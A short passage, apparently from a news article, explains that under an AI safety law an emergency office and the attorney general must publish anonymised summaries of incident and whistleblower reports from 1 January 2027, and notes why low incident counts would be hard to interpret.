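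The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027. The emergency office must then publish an anonymised summary of incident reports, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies were safer, that they were not reporting, or that what happened did not qualify as an incident under the law.
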